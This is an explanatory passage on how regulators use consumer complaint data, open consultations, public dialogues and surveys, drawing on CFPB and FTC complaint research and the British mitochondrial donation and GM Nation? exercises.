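The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates American lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting agencies. Its complaint form asks consumers to identify the company, the type of product and the kind of problem, and lets them describe what happened in their own words. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the Bureau forwarded 90% of the complaints it received in 2025 to the companies concerned, nearly always within a day. It passed 3% to other agencies and found it could not act on the remaining 7%.

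The company has 15 days to reply to both the consumer and the Bureau, or 60 if it first explains why it needs longer. It must also report the outcome. In 2025 companies offered only an explanation in 53% of cases. In another 37% they fixed a problem without paying money, for example by correcting a credit report, and in fewer than 1% they paid money. They returned most of the rest without a full answer, often because they suspected fraud.

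Until August 2026 the Bureau also published the consumer's account in a public database, if the consumer agreed and the company confirmed that the person was a customer. Its analysts read these accounts and count complaints by company, product and place. Some of the patterns they find do not depend on who chose to complain. For example, companies failed to answer 31% of student loan complaints on time in 2025, compared with fewer than 1% of all complaints. The Bureau can calculate these rates because it knows how many complaints it sent to companies.

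Complaints also supply leads for enforcement. The FTC pools the complaints it receives with those sent to other federal and state agencies and to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private non-profits, in a database called Consumer Sentinel. Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, explains in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018) that officials use it to learn what companies are doing and to judge whether they are breaking the law. Enforcement can also lead to more complaints. Complaints about bank accounts jumped in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases, presumably because the news prompted other customers to write in.

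### Harm that has already happened

Complaints show how the people a statute protects are faring, but they reveal much less about how those people would weigh one benefit against another.

In 2025 some bank customers complained to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that scammers had emptied their accounts, and others that their bank had held back a deposit while it checked for fraud. Stricter checks would protect more people from scammers but leave more people waiting for their wages. The Bureau can count both sets of complaints, but the totals don't show how long a delay customers would accept for a given cut in fraud. Nobody asked the complainants this, and the many customers who had neither problem did not write in.

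Complaint data generally leaves out satisfied customers. A product that ruins a hundred people can produce the same complaints whether it helps a million others or nobody. Complaints also miss harm that the victim has not noticed, such as a small charge on an unread bank statement.

### How many victims does a complaint stand for?

The number of complaints depends on two things:

complaints = people harmed × chance that a harmed person complains

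A regulator can count complaints, but the count alone doesn't show how many victims there were or what share of them complained. A thousand complaints could come from 2,000 victims, half of whom complained, or from a million victims, of whom one in a thousand did.

In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used three surveys that the FTC sponsored between 2005 and 2017 to estimate how often fraud victims complain. About 45% had complained to somebody beyond family and friends, usually the seller. Only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, so each of those complaints represented about 20 victims on average.

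Complaint rates for particular frauds can be far from that average. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims had complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product had. At those rates, 100 complaints would represent about 500 victims of debt-relief fraud but more than 10,000 buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products.

### Nine frauds with victim lists

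Raval could directly measure the chance that a victim complained, because the authorities had obtained the customer records of some of the companies they had taken action against. He found nine completed cases with both a list of victims and at least 150 complaints. The FTC could not disclose the name of the largest case.

| Case | Type of fraud | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
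|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 |
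| PHLG | Money transfers for impostors | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 |

Ranking the nine cases by complaints rather than victims puts five of them in the wrong place. SimplePure had more than twice as many victims as WinFixer but about 40% fewer complaints. Guidance drew the fewest complaints, although it had nearly four times as many victims as MoneyNow. Complaint counts do separate the huge frauds from the small ones, but they greatly understate the difference in size. Case B had about 6,800 times as many victims as MoneyNow but only 16 times as many complaints.

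People who lose more are more likely to complain. Average losses in the five largest cases were about $30 to $110, while MoneyNow's victims lost about $2,800 each. Complaints might therefore be a better guide for a regulator concerned with the money lost than for one concerned with the number of victims, but they are still unreliable. Based on Raval's approximate averages, AdvStrategy took about $25 million and WinFixer about $18 million, yet AdvStrategy attracted less than a third as many complaints.

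The true spread is probably wider than the table suggests. A fraud with 100,000 victims who complained as rarely as Case B's would have produced 35 complaints, too few for Raval's study and perhaps too few to prompt an investigation.

### The places that complain less

Complaint records seldom include race, so Raval compared areas instead of individuals. He matched the addresses of victims and complainants to census data for 28,604 postal areas (zip codes). His statistical model estimated how each feature of an area, including its racial make-up, income and education, affected the numbers of victims and complaints per resident.

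The gap between those two effects shows how victims' willingness to complain changes with an area's population. If β_V is the effect of an area's Black population share on victims and β_C its effect on complaints, moving from 0% to 100% Black multiplies the ratio of complaints to victims by e^(β_C − β_V). This multiplier was estimated at 0.39, a fall of 61%, and the equivalent fall for the Hispanic share was 43%. If a thousand victims in an area with no Black residents sent ten complaints, a thousand victims in an otherwise similar area where everyone is Black would send about four.

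The Ideal case shows how this could mislead an investigator. Areas with a Black majority had 162% more victims per resident than the national average, but only 82% more complaints. An investigator relying on complaints would have seen that the fraud was concentrated in these areas but underestimated how concentrated it was.

The pattern held in most of the nine cases, but it was statistically significant in only six for the Black share and five for the Hispanic share. Comparing areas cannot prove that the Black or Hispanic residents were the ones who did not complain. Anderson surveyed individuals and found that Latinos were less likely to complain, but that differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. He counted complaints to anyone, including the seller, so both findings can be right.

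### Why victims stay silent

Some victims may not know that a company has cheated them, or where to report it. If this were the main reason for the gap, the gap should shrink when losses are large, because someone who has lost thousands of dollars knows it and has good reason to find the right office. Raval compared the five cases with losses up to $110 with the three where victims lost thousands. The fall associated with the Black share was larger in the high-loss cases, at 80% compared with 52% in the low-loss cases. The fall associated with the Hispanic share was smaller in the high-loss cases, at 47% compared with 76%, but still substantial.

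Raval then looked at distrust of government as a possible explanation. In a long-running national survey, Black and Hispanic Americans were slightly more likely than white Americans to trust government administrators. Complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are not part of the government, showed a similar gap, though this evidence is less clear than the survey's. The fall associated with the Black share was 82% for government complaints and 51% for the Better Business Bureaus. Raval thought the mix of cases might explain the difference. In the Ideal case, which had many complaints of both kinds, the figures were 70% and 63%.

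Explanations based on language or fear of immigration officers did not fit the data either. The Hispanic gap was large in areas with few foreign-born residents and seemed to reverse where half the residents were born abroad, though the estimates are imprecise.

The remaining explanation was trust in other people. In the same survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. People who feel excluded from society may see little point in helping to catch a fraudster. Raval reached this explanation largely by eliminating the others and calls the evidence for it limited. If he is right, advertising the complaint line would bring in more complaints without closing the gap, and agencies would do better to work through local organisations that people already trust.

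### Giving some complaints more weight

A regulator can also correct the complaint figures it already has by weighting them. Raval inverted his model to predict how many victims each complaint represents in a given area, and used the result as a weight, with the median area set at 1. Half of all areas had weights between 0.86 and 1.19, but the typical area with a Black majority had a weight of 1.97, so each complaint from it would count about double. In Los Angeles, complaints from Malibu and Santa Monica would count for less than one each, and those from South Central and East LA for more than two.

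He applied the weights to all 2015 fraud complaints in Consumer Sentinel. Areas where everyone was Black had 30–40% more complaints per resident than areas with no Black residents, but after weighting, their estimated rate of victims was about 3.5 times as high. Almost entirely Hispanic areas had about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but a slightly higher estimated rate of victims.

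The method needs victim lists, which regulators rarely have, and assumes that nine frauds are representative of the rest. Weights that mostly stay below 2.5 cannot correct the larger distortion, a 400-fold difference in complaint rates between one fraud and another, and an area that sends no complaints still scores zero whatever its weight. Weighting can help a regulator compare neighbourhoods, but it is much less useful for deciding which company to investigate.

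### A new website and 28% more complaints

On 22 October 2020 the FTC replaced its online complaint form overnight, without advance notice. Grosz and Raval used this as a natural experiment in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (2025). They fitted one trend to daily complaints in the 60 days before the change and another to the 60 days after, then measured the jump between the two. Online complaints rose by 28%.

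The FTC's old complaint form had seven steps. It warned people near the start that the agency could not resolve individual complaints and did not let them tell their story until the sixth step. The new form had two steps, began with the story and asked people to protect their community. Grosz and Raval found no increase in visitors to the site, but more of the people who started a complaint finished it. Complaints by phone and to other bodies did not jump. People also gave more detail, such as their age and the company's name, which investigators need to find witnesses or bring a case.

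A better web page caused the sudden 28% rise in fraud complaints. An analyst who tracked only the number of complaints would have mistaken the increase for a rise in fraud.

The extra complaints were shorter, easier to read and more often about impostors and unwanted sales calls, which annoy many people but cost few of them money. They also came somewhat more often from areas where victims had rarely complained before. But the racial gap did not close. Grosz and Raval, who inferred ethnicity from people's names, estimated increases of 31% among white complainants, 27% among Black complainants and 24% among Latino complainants. This fits Raval's earlier argument that awkward forms are not the main reason for the gap.

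### One person, 14,598 complaints

Estimating the number of victims from the number of complaints assumes that each person complains once, but some people complain far more often. From July to September 2025, Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman received 16,649 complaints. One person made 14,598 of them, about 159 a day, and two others made another 1,929. The Ombudsman's *Quarterly Reports* record what happened as these three people complained less.

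| Quarter | All complaints | Complaints the ombudsman could act on |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 16,649 | 59 |
| October–December 2025 | 4,128 | 51 |
| January–March 2026 | 632 | 39 |
| April–June 2026 | 331 | 57 |

The total number of complaints fell by 98% in nine months, while the number of usable complaints ended about where it began. Anyone using the total to measure noise would have concluded that Australia had almost solved the problem.

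The American figures are less extreme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025, according to its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns*. Of those people, 168 sent 16,291 (62%), and one person in Denton, Texas, sent 3,387. The FAA publishes the number of people next to the number of complaints, which is an easy and effective way to correct for repeat complaints. But counting people understates how much the noise bothers the person in Denton, who may live under a flight path and have a good reason for every message. A regulator can find that out by reading a few of the messages.

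### The Bureau's flood

Repeat complaints, third parties and software all affect the data of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Bureau received about 352,000 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit reports and similar files, which lenders, landlords and some employers use to judge whether a person is reliable.

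One credit reporting error can lead to several complaints. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each keep a file on most American adults, so a wrong entry may appear in all three files. The Bureau's form lets a person complain about up to four companies at once. The 5.8 million credit reporting complaints must therefore have come from far fewer people.

On 24 June 2026, the CFPB said that unless it dealt with abuse of its complaint system, it "cannot rely upon" the data as a reliable reflection of market conditions or consumers' actual experiences (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026). It blamed credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports, and social media influencers who urge followers to complain. It also named AI tools that act for consumers and new businesses that try to raise credit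 scores by disputing accurate information.

The Bureau did not estimate how much each had contributed. In its annual report in March, it had emphasized language models and AI agents, which it said "empower bad actors to flood the system". These tools may well explain part of the recent doubling, but complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots that could draft a complaint were widely available.

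It is also hard to say how many of the complaints were false. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 to the Bureau on suspicion of fraud and 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of those they received. One of the three big credit reporting agencies made more than 90% of the fraud returns. That agency is judging complaints against itself, and since people can send the same complaint to all three at once, it probably applies the label more freely than its competitors.

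Other figures suggest that many complaints were justified. In 2025 the three agencies closed 2.1 million complaints, about two in five of those about them, by correcting or deleting something or giving other non-monetary help. They closed 1.3 million this way in 2024. But the Bureau found that companies had used this category inconsistently, and an agency overwhelmed by disputes might delete an accurate entry rather than check it.

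The Bureau's totals differ slightly. The annual report gives 5.8 million credit reporting complaints in 2025, 3,654% more than in 2019, while the June statement gives "more than five million" and an increase of more than 3,700%. Rounding the 2019 figure down to 150,000 would account for the higher percentage. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* attributes a much lower 2025 total to the Bureau, 2.6 million, which probably comes from another period or a narrower count.

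### Identity checks and their critics

The CFPB has made complaining harder. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, since February 2026 people with a credit reporting problem have had to read warnings that they must first dispute the entry with the credit reporting agency and wait for its answer or for 45 days to pass. They must also attest to what they say. Anyone opening an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The CFPB also plans to check postal addresses and wants third parties to declare their involvement.

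Industry lawyers welcomed the changes. Joann Needleman of the law firm Clark Hill told National Mortgage News that duplicate, boilerplate complaints made real disputes hard to find. But Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection company and might be expected to want fewer complaints, predicted that the extra checks would deter honest complaints while barely reducing frivolous ones. He particularly objected to proposed limits on complaints from one phone number or internet address, since poor families often share a phone and people in a crisis may file from a library or a shelter.

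Consumer groups made similar objections. Tom Feltner of Americans for Financial Reform warned of a "chilling effect" on people seeking help with all kinds of problems (Clark, 2026, *CFPB's Revised Complaint Process Draws Mixed Reviews*). Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center argued, in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America, that the law that created the Bureau does not require people to contact the credit agencies first. The Bureau instead relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets out how to dispute an entry. Critics also doubt the Bureau's motives because it has proposed cutting its complaint-handling team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025, as WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports.

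The FTC's redesign removed obstacles and raised complaints by 28%, so adding obstacles will probably discourage many honest people, much as identity checks on public comments would. The redesign offers only weak support for the claim that minority groups will suffer most, because it changed their complaint rates by about as much as everyone else's. But it shortened a form that never required a mobile phone, so it may not be a good guide to whom a phone requirement would discourage. Credit repair firms can buy phones, and because they file complaints for a living, they will put up with more inconvenience than a person with one mistake on a credit report.

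The Bureau could test this by calling a random sample of complainants, before and after it introduces each new check, to ask whether they wrote the complaint and what happened to them. Comparing the two samples would show whether the check had removed mostly false complaints or mostly true ones.

### Hiding the stories

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their problems, along with its charts of the complaint data. It said the accounts were unverified, one-sided and a "less-than-representative sample", and that they harmed companies' reputations and could mislead consumers.

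Scott Pluta, who ran the Bureau's complaint office when it built the database, answered these points in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026). The Bureau published an account only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer, and the company could publish a reply beside it. Pluta conceded that the complaints were not representative but said the Bureau had never claimed they were. He also noted that the Bureau consulted for 60 days before it began publishing the accounts, and answered 137 detailed submissions and about 30,000 letters, but did not consult before it stopped publishing them.

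The Bureau is right that complaints are unrepresentative, but this undermines the counts more than the stories. One truthful account can expose an illegal fee even if few people report it, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people paid the fee. The stories also help outsiders spot the duplicate complaints that worry the Bureau.

Reporters had used the accounts to find stories. Jacobs (2026) describes returning to them repeatedly for investigations in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG argued that publicity gave companies a reason to fix problems.

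The Bureau still collects the accounts and shares them with other agencies, so regulators have lost none of the evidence. However, its acting director has sharply cut enforcement and supervision, which makes the Bureau less likely to act on them. The old accounts remain in its online reading room, but outsiders must now request new ones under freedom of information law.

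## What happened when several tools were put to the same question

A regulator that uses only one tool can't tell how far the tool's bias has misled it, because it has no other result for comparison. In two British exercises, the answers to an open questionnaire can be compared with a representative survey and the views of small recruited groups. In 2012 the fertility regulator asked the public whether clinics should offer a new way to prevent an inherited disease, and in 2003 there was a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Neither included a full deliberative poll. Complaint data could not have helped, because patients could not yet have the treatment and farmers were not yet growing the crops commercially.

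### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria power the body's cells and carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause incurable and sometimes fatal disease. A clinic can keep a mother from passing them on by moving the nuclear DNA, which holds almost all of a person's genes, from her egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child then has DNA from three people. In 2012 British law allowed these techniques in research but not in treatment.

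The government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA ran the project with Sciencewise and used five methods. *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) gives Sciencewise's own account of the results.

| Method | People | How they came to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London | About 30 in each | Recruited to give a broad mix | In favour, if safe |
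| Survey | 979 | Interviewers filled quotas in 175 places | Over half positive |
| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 92 | Chose to attend | Mixed, leaning in favour |
| Patient focus group | 6 | Affected by the disease | In favour of letting families choose |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 | Chose to reply | Slightly more against than for |

Supporters mostly argued that the techniques would let parents have healthy children who were genetically their own. Their approval depended on the risks. About half of survey respondents thought that applying medical research leads to unforeseen side effects, yet over half were positive about this use of it.

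Respondents to the open questionnaire first gave their views on offering the techniques to people at risk of passing on the disease. Of the 1,235 who replied, 502 (41%) found the techniques unacceptable and 455 (37%) were broadly in favour, with 349 accepting both techniques and 106 accepting them with caveats. The other 278 fell into neither group. Opponents often argued that the techniques interfered with the natural or spiritual side of reproduction, or that any manipulation of embryos in a laboratory was wrong.

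In March 2013 the HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, announced that the regulator had found "broad support" for mitochondrial replacement, the Progress Educational Trust reported. The HFEA formally concluded that there was "general support", so long as the treatment was safe enough and properly regulated, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*.

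### Did the regulator misread its own data?

The next day the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group that opposes inheritable genetic modification, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting its results. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, pointed out that the open questionnaire had by far the most participants and that "the majority" of them disagreed with the techniques. So did about 300 of the 503 letters and emails that did not follow the questionnaire, they wrote. On a later question about who should have access to the treatment, 551 of 1,143 people chose not permitting it at all.

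The word "majority" is slightly too strong, because adding the letters to the replies to the first question gives 802 opponents out of 1,738, or 46%. But opponents outnumbered supporters, and would have even if all the remaining letters had been in favour.

This matters less than Cussins and Shanks supposed, because respondents chose to take part and campaigners had been urging people to write in. In *Please respond urgently to consultation on mitochondrial disease* (2012), issued a week before the deadline, the anti-abortion group SPUC asked its supporters to reply and offered them "simple points that can be made". The Catholic Anscombe Bioethics Centre published guidance on the questions, and a briefing on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society itself called a strong response "imperative". All of this was legitimate, and nobody has worked out how many of the 502 opponents came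 through such appeals, but the number of opponents can't show how common their view was in the country.

The HFEA was therefore right not to treat the questionnaire as a vote. But "broad" was a generous description of a survey in which a little over half were positive, and the HFEA put the detailed figures that pointed the other way in an annex to its report. Ministers were more careful in their statement to Parliament that July, which reported general support but acknowledged that many respondents had "significant reservations on ethical grounds" (Parallel Parliament, *Mitochondria Replacement*, 2013).

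Cussins and Shanks also criticised the methods that had produced the favourable results. The survey began with general questions about science and research and reached "the more ethically challenging subjects" only later, which they called a classic way to get the answer you want. People who have just agreed that medical research does good may feel pressure to be consistent. The HFEA could have measured this effect by asking a random half of the sample the mitochondrial questions first. Without such a test, nobody can say how much the order affected the result.

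Their other complaint was about the workshops, where one study had caused uncertainty and concern in the early groups. The organisers dropped it from the later ones because they thought it was tangential. The HFEA's own report said that some participants' trust in the techniques' safety was "relatively fragile, and easily disrupted by new information". The organisers may have been right about the study, but participants had made safety a condition of their support, so removing safety evidence that had worried people was bound to look like managing the result. The organisers could have kept the study and had one expert explain why it mattered and another why it did not.

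The sponsors had commissioned an independent evaluation, which appeared that July. In *Evaluation of the project*, Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) called the exercise a success and rated the workshops its strongest part. They criticised the survey and questionnaires for "a lack of precision and poise" in how the HFEA's contractor had written and ordered the questions, which gives some support to the complaint about the survey. However, they had watched the workshops and meetings in person and judged the survey and the open questionnaire mainly from documents, so they knew the workshops much better than the strands they criticised. In Cardiff they noticed some apathy among participants, who doubted that the results would affect policy.

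The results did reach policy. The UK government consulted again in 2014, on draft regulations, and received 1,857 responses. Four in five only said whether they supported or opposed the principle, and ministers kept to their position on the key details. Parliament passed the regulations on 24 February 2015, making Britain the first country to allow the treatment.

### GM Nation?

Nine years before the HFEA's exercise, Britain held a much larger and angrier debate about GM crops. Retailers had withdrawn GM tomato paste, campaigners had destroyed trial crops, and an advisory commission had told the government to hold a public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The debate, called *GM Nation?*, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. A steering board with members from across the range of opinion oversaw it. An estimated 20,000 people came to more than 600 open meetings,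 most organised by local groups (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*).

Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, on paper or online, and 36,557 people did. The form had 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two questions that people answered in their own words. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints the steering board's analysis. The board estimated that 54% of respondents wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there were no risk of contaminating other crops, and 13% wanted more research first. Only 2% found the crops acceptable in any circumstances. About 8% were happy to eat GM food and 86% were not.

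The respondents were fairly representative of the country. Women made up 54% of them, compared with 51% of the population, and 26% came from the South East, the same as its share of the population. Under-35s were slightly under-represented. The South West was badly over-represented, with 22% of the forms and 8% of the population. Weighting by region would still have changed little, because every group the board examined was broadly hostile to GM.

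The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented companies such as Monsanto, claimed that cluster analysis showed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, as McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald. The figure probably came from the board's analysis, in which it sorted respondents by their pattern of answers and labelled 47% "implacably opposed" and 32% "somewhat opposed", a total of 79%. But people can give similar answers without anyone organising them. The board had also looked for copied text in a random sample of 200 written answers and found three people who had submitted an identical list. That check would have missed anyone who answered a campaigner's appeal in their own words.

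### The survey beside the forms

The steering board had not commissioned a representative survey. Rowe and colleagues, who were evaluating the debate unpaid because its budget didn't cover an evaluation, arranged one. The polling firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes between July and September 2003. According to MORI's *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against.

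The 36% is the share who opposed GM food, strongly or mildly, while the 54% on the forms is the share who wanted the crops never to be grown, so the two can't be compared directly. The evaluators had MORI put the debate's own statements to the sample, which allows a better comparison.

| Statement | Agreed on the open forms | Agreed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
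| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The people who filled in forms had almost typical worries, but were very unusual in seeing no benefit to weigh against them. If the survey was right, people who did not accept the benefit to developing countries were (87 ÷ 13) ÷ (44 ÷ 56), or about 8.5 times, as likely to send in a form as people who did. This is close to the tenfold difference in the invented example of the 14,000 letters. For the statement about health, the same calculation gives only 2.3.

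The evaluators concluded that the debate had correctly captured widespread concern but had overstated outright rejection. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) quotes Nick Pidgeon, who directed the research group, as saying that opposition was "probably lower than indicated" in many of the findings. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005), a later paper on the same data, describes public opinion as fragmented, with considerable ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

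Campaigners disputed this. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* (2004) complained that the evaluation team included the Institute of Food Research, which it considered friendly to GM, and that other polls agreed with the debate. The second complaint has some merit. MORI had asked the same question about GM food twice earlier that year and found 56% opposed in February and 46% in June. Either opinion softened very quickly, or earlier questions in each questionnaire influenced the answers, so the 36% is an unreliable estimate of opposition in 2003. The matched statements are much stronger evidence, because a change in opinion over one summer can't explain a 43-point difference on identical wording.

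### What 77 people did in a fortnight

As a check on the open meetings, the steering board recruited 77 members of the public with no strong involvement in the issue and divided them into ten groups, which it called "narrow but deep". Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the participants read whatever they could find about GM, including the official materials, and kept diaries. They filled in the feedback form at the start and again on arriving at the second meeting, much as participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questionnaire twice.

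The participants were less certain than the people who had sent in forms, and most began with no fixed position. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they did not want early commercial growing either, but they favoured delay over a ban and were readier to accept possible benefits such as cheaper medicines. Over the fortnight they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks, and by the end they were almost completely uncertain about long-term health effects.

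The board took this as evidence that the people who came forward were not an unrepresentative activist minority with different values from everyone else. Two scientists, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, objected in a letter to *Nature* that a control group should differ from the main group in only one respect, whereas the recruited groups differed from the open respondents both in how they came to take part and in what they had done for two weeks. Even if the two sets of answers had matched exactly, nobody could have told whether the public had agreed with the activists all along or had come to agree with them by reading. The organisers later played down the claim that the open respondents were representative and stressed what the groups showed about how opinions change.

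The groups were weak evidence even for that purpose. The board did not choose the 77 participants at random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Newspapers were running many GM stories at the time, and no comparison group filled in the form twice without doing the reading. The change in the groups' answers could therefore have come from the materials, the news, or being asked to spend a fortnight looking for problems.

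### Who answered, what they had learned or how the question was put

The tools could have produced different results because different people answered, because some had learned more, or because the questions differed. The two exercises support these explanations to very different degrees.

GM Nation? gives good evidence that self-selection produced most of the gap between its forms and the survey. Both used the same statements, so wording cannot explain the gap. What people learned in the debate also seems to have mattered little. Respondents who had read the booklet answered like those who had not, the 22% who had taken no part in the debate beyond filling in the form answered like the rest, and nearly three quarters of all respondents said that the debate had not changed their views. The remaining difference is that people may agree with a statement out of politeness to an interviewer in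 their home, which they have no reason to do when filling in a form alone. That could account for a few points of the 43-point gap on developing countries, but probably not much more.

Learning explains less of the hostility to GM than the steering board suggested. The board told the government that people's attitudes harden the more they engage with GM. Much of its evidence was that the least involved respondents were also the least hostile, but this would also be true if hostile people were keener to get involved. The organisers compared answers over time only for the recruited groups, whose attitudes did harden. But those groups ended up wanting a delay, while over half of the people who sent in forms wanted a permanent ban. The evaluators' report called the board's analysis "methodologically worrying", according to GMWatch's press cuttings.

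Watermeyer and Rowe attributed the mismatch on mitochondrial donation to learning. They argued that a questionnaire draws out instant reactions, while people in a workshop can ask questions, hear from others and think again. That could explain why the workshops were more favourable than the open questionnaire, but it does not fit the survey. Over half of the 979 people whom interviewers stopped to question were positive, although they had learned least of all. Many of the people who answered the seven questions on the HFEA's website had probably thought about the subject for longer. Some of them also believed that any manipulation of embryos is wrong, and a workshop on the safety data would give them no reason to change their minds.

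Self-selection fits the HFEA's results better, because the people whom recruiters and interviewers picked came out in favour, while those who volunteered to fill in the questionnaire came out against. The open meetings also drew volunteers, many of them already engaged in the issue, but leaned in favour. Self-selection can push results in either direction, depending on who hears about an event and who cares enough to travel to London or Manchester for it.

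However, question wording can't be ruled out as a reason for the difference between the HFEA's two results. After a run of general questions, the survey asked people how positive they felt, while the open questionnaire asked directly about offering the treatment. The difference was also much smaller than in GM Nation?, so a modest effect from question order could explain a good part of it. The HFEA planned a representative survey from the start, as Pidgeon and colleagues had recommended after GM Nation?, but did not get its full benefit. If it had asked the 979 people in the survey the open questionnaire's first question, word for word, it could have answered the charge of misreading its data by comparing two figures.

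### The four tools side by side

The easiest way for a sponsor to distort a public dialogue or a deliberative poll is to leave something out of the materials, because participants are unlikely to notice. After Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll across the European Union, 65% of those who had read most of the briefing judged it balanced and 11% thought it favoured some positions. These ratings may not reveal omissions, because readers new to a subject are better at spotting a loaded sentence than a missing study.

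| | Open consultation | Public dialogue | Deliberative poll | Complaint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is heard | Anyone who chooses to reply, often organised interests | People whom recruiters pick to fill quotas | A random sample, less those who decline | People who know they were harmed and bother to say so |
| What it measures | Arguments, evidence and strength of feeling | Reasons, conditions and points of disagreement | Considered opinion, in percentages | Harm that has already happened |
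| Typical size | A few replies to several thousand, and occasionally millions | 20 to 160 people | 200 to 500 people | Hundreds to millions of records |
| Main bias | Self-selection | The sponsor's framing, and too few people to count | Low attendance, and one set of materials for everyone | Some victims complain far more readily than others |
| Cheapest way to distort it | Send letters in other people's names, at about 50 cents each | Narrow the question or drop an awkward study | Leave a topic out of the briefing and ask about it anyway | File the same grievance again and again, or make the form harder to finish |

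## What regulators may do with the results, and what they do

An accurate finding about what the public values may have no effect on a regulator's decision, even if officials follow every rule. Suppose the regulator in the solvent case runs a deliberative poll. After a weekend with toxicologists and engineers, 60% of participants want a limit of 2 micrograms per litre instead of 5, knowing that the stricter limit would cost a further £60 million a year and prevent about two cancers. Officials must then work out whether the law lets them use this result, what it is evidence of, how much weight it deserves and how to explain what they did with it.

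### From finding to decision

Whether officials may use the results depends on the statute. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards under the Clean Air Act. In 2015 it held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants under another part of the same Act. A poll on what people would pay for cleaner air could therefore help the EPA decide whether to regulate toxic emissions from power plants, but the agency would risk losing in court if it relied on the poll to set a national air-quality standard.

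How much the public can change depends as much on timing as on the law. If a regulator asks people only after it has written its proposal, they can usually change little more than the details. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* that American agencies mostly ask at this stage, so participation often comes "too late to matter".

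Officials then have to separate facts from values, because some of the 60% may have wanted the stricter limit only because they doubted the toxicologists' estimates. The regulator could check by asking participants whether they would still want the stricter limit if it prevented no cancers, or if it prevented eight. Some answers mix facts and values. When 85% of the British public agreed in 2003 that not enough was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, they were describing the state of the research and also judging how much research is enough. Officials can dismiss all of such an answer as ignorance if they dislike it, or present all of it as a value if they like it.

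No formula sets how much weight a poll should get against expert evidence or the interests of a minority. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) gives the example of a city with ten districts of equal size that needs ten power plants. Nine districts would vote to put all the plants in the tenth, and would win with 90% of the vote. If each vote counted in proportion to what the voter stood to gain or lose, the result would be a tie, because compared with one plant per district, nine people would each avoid one plant for every person who got nine more. The choice of counting rule therefore largely decides the result. The same problem would arise in the solvent case if 60% had voted against the stricter limit, since most of them would not drink the water.

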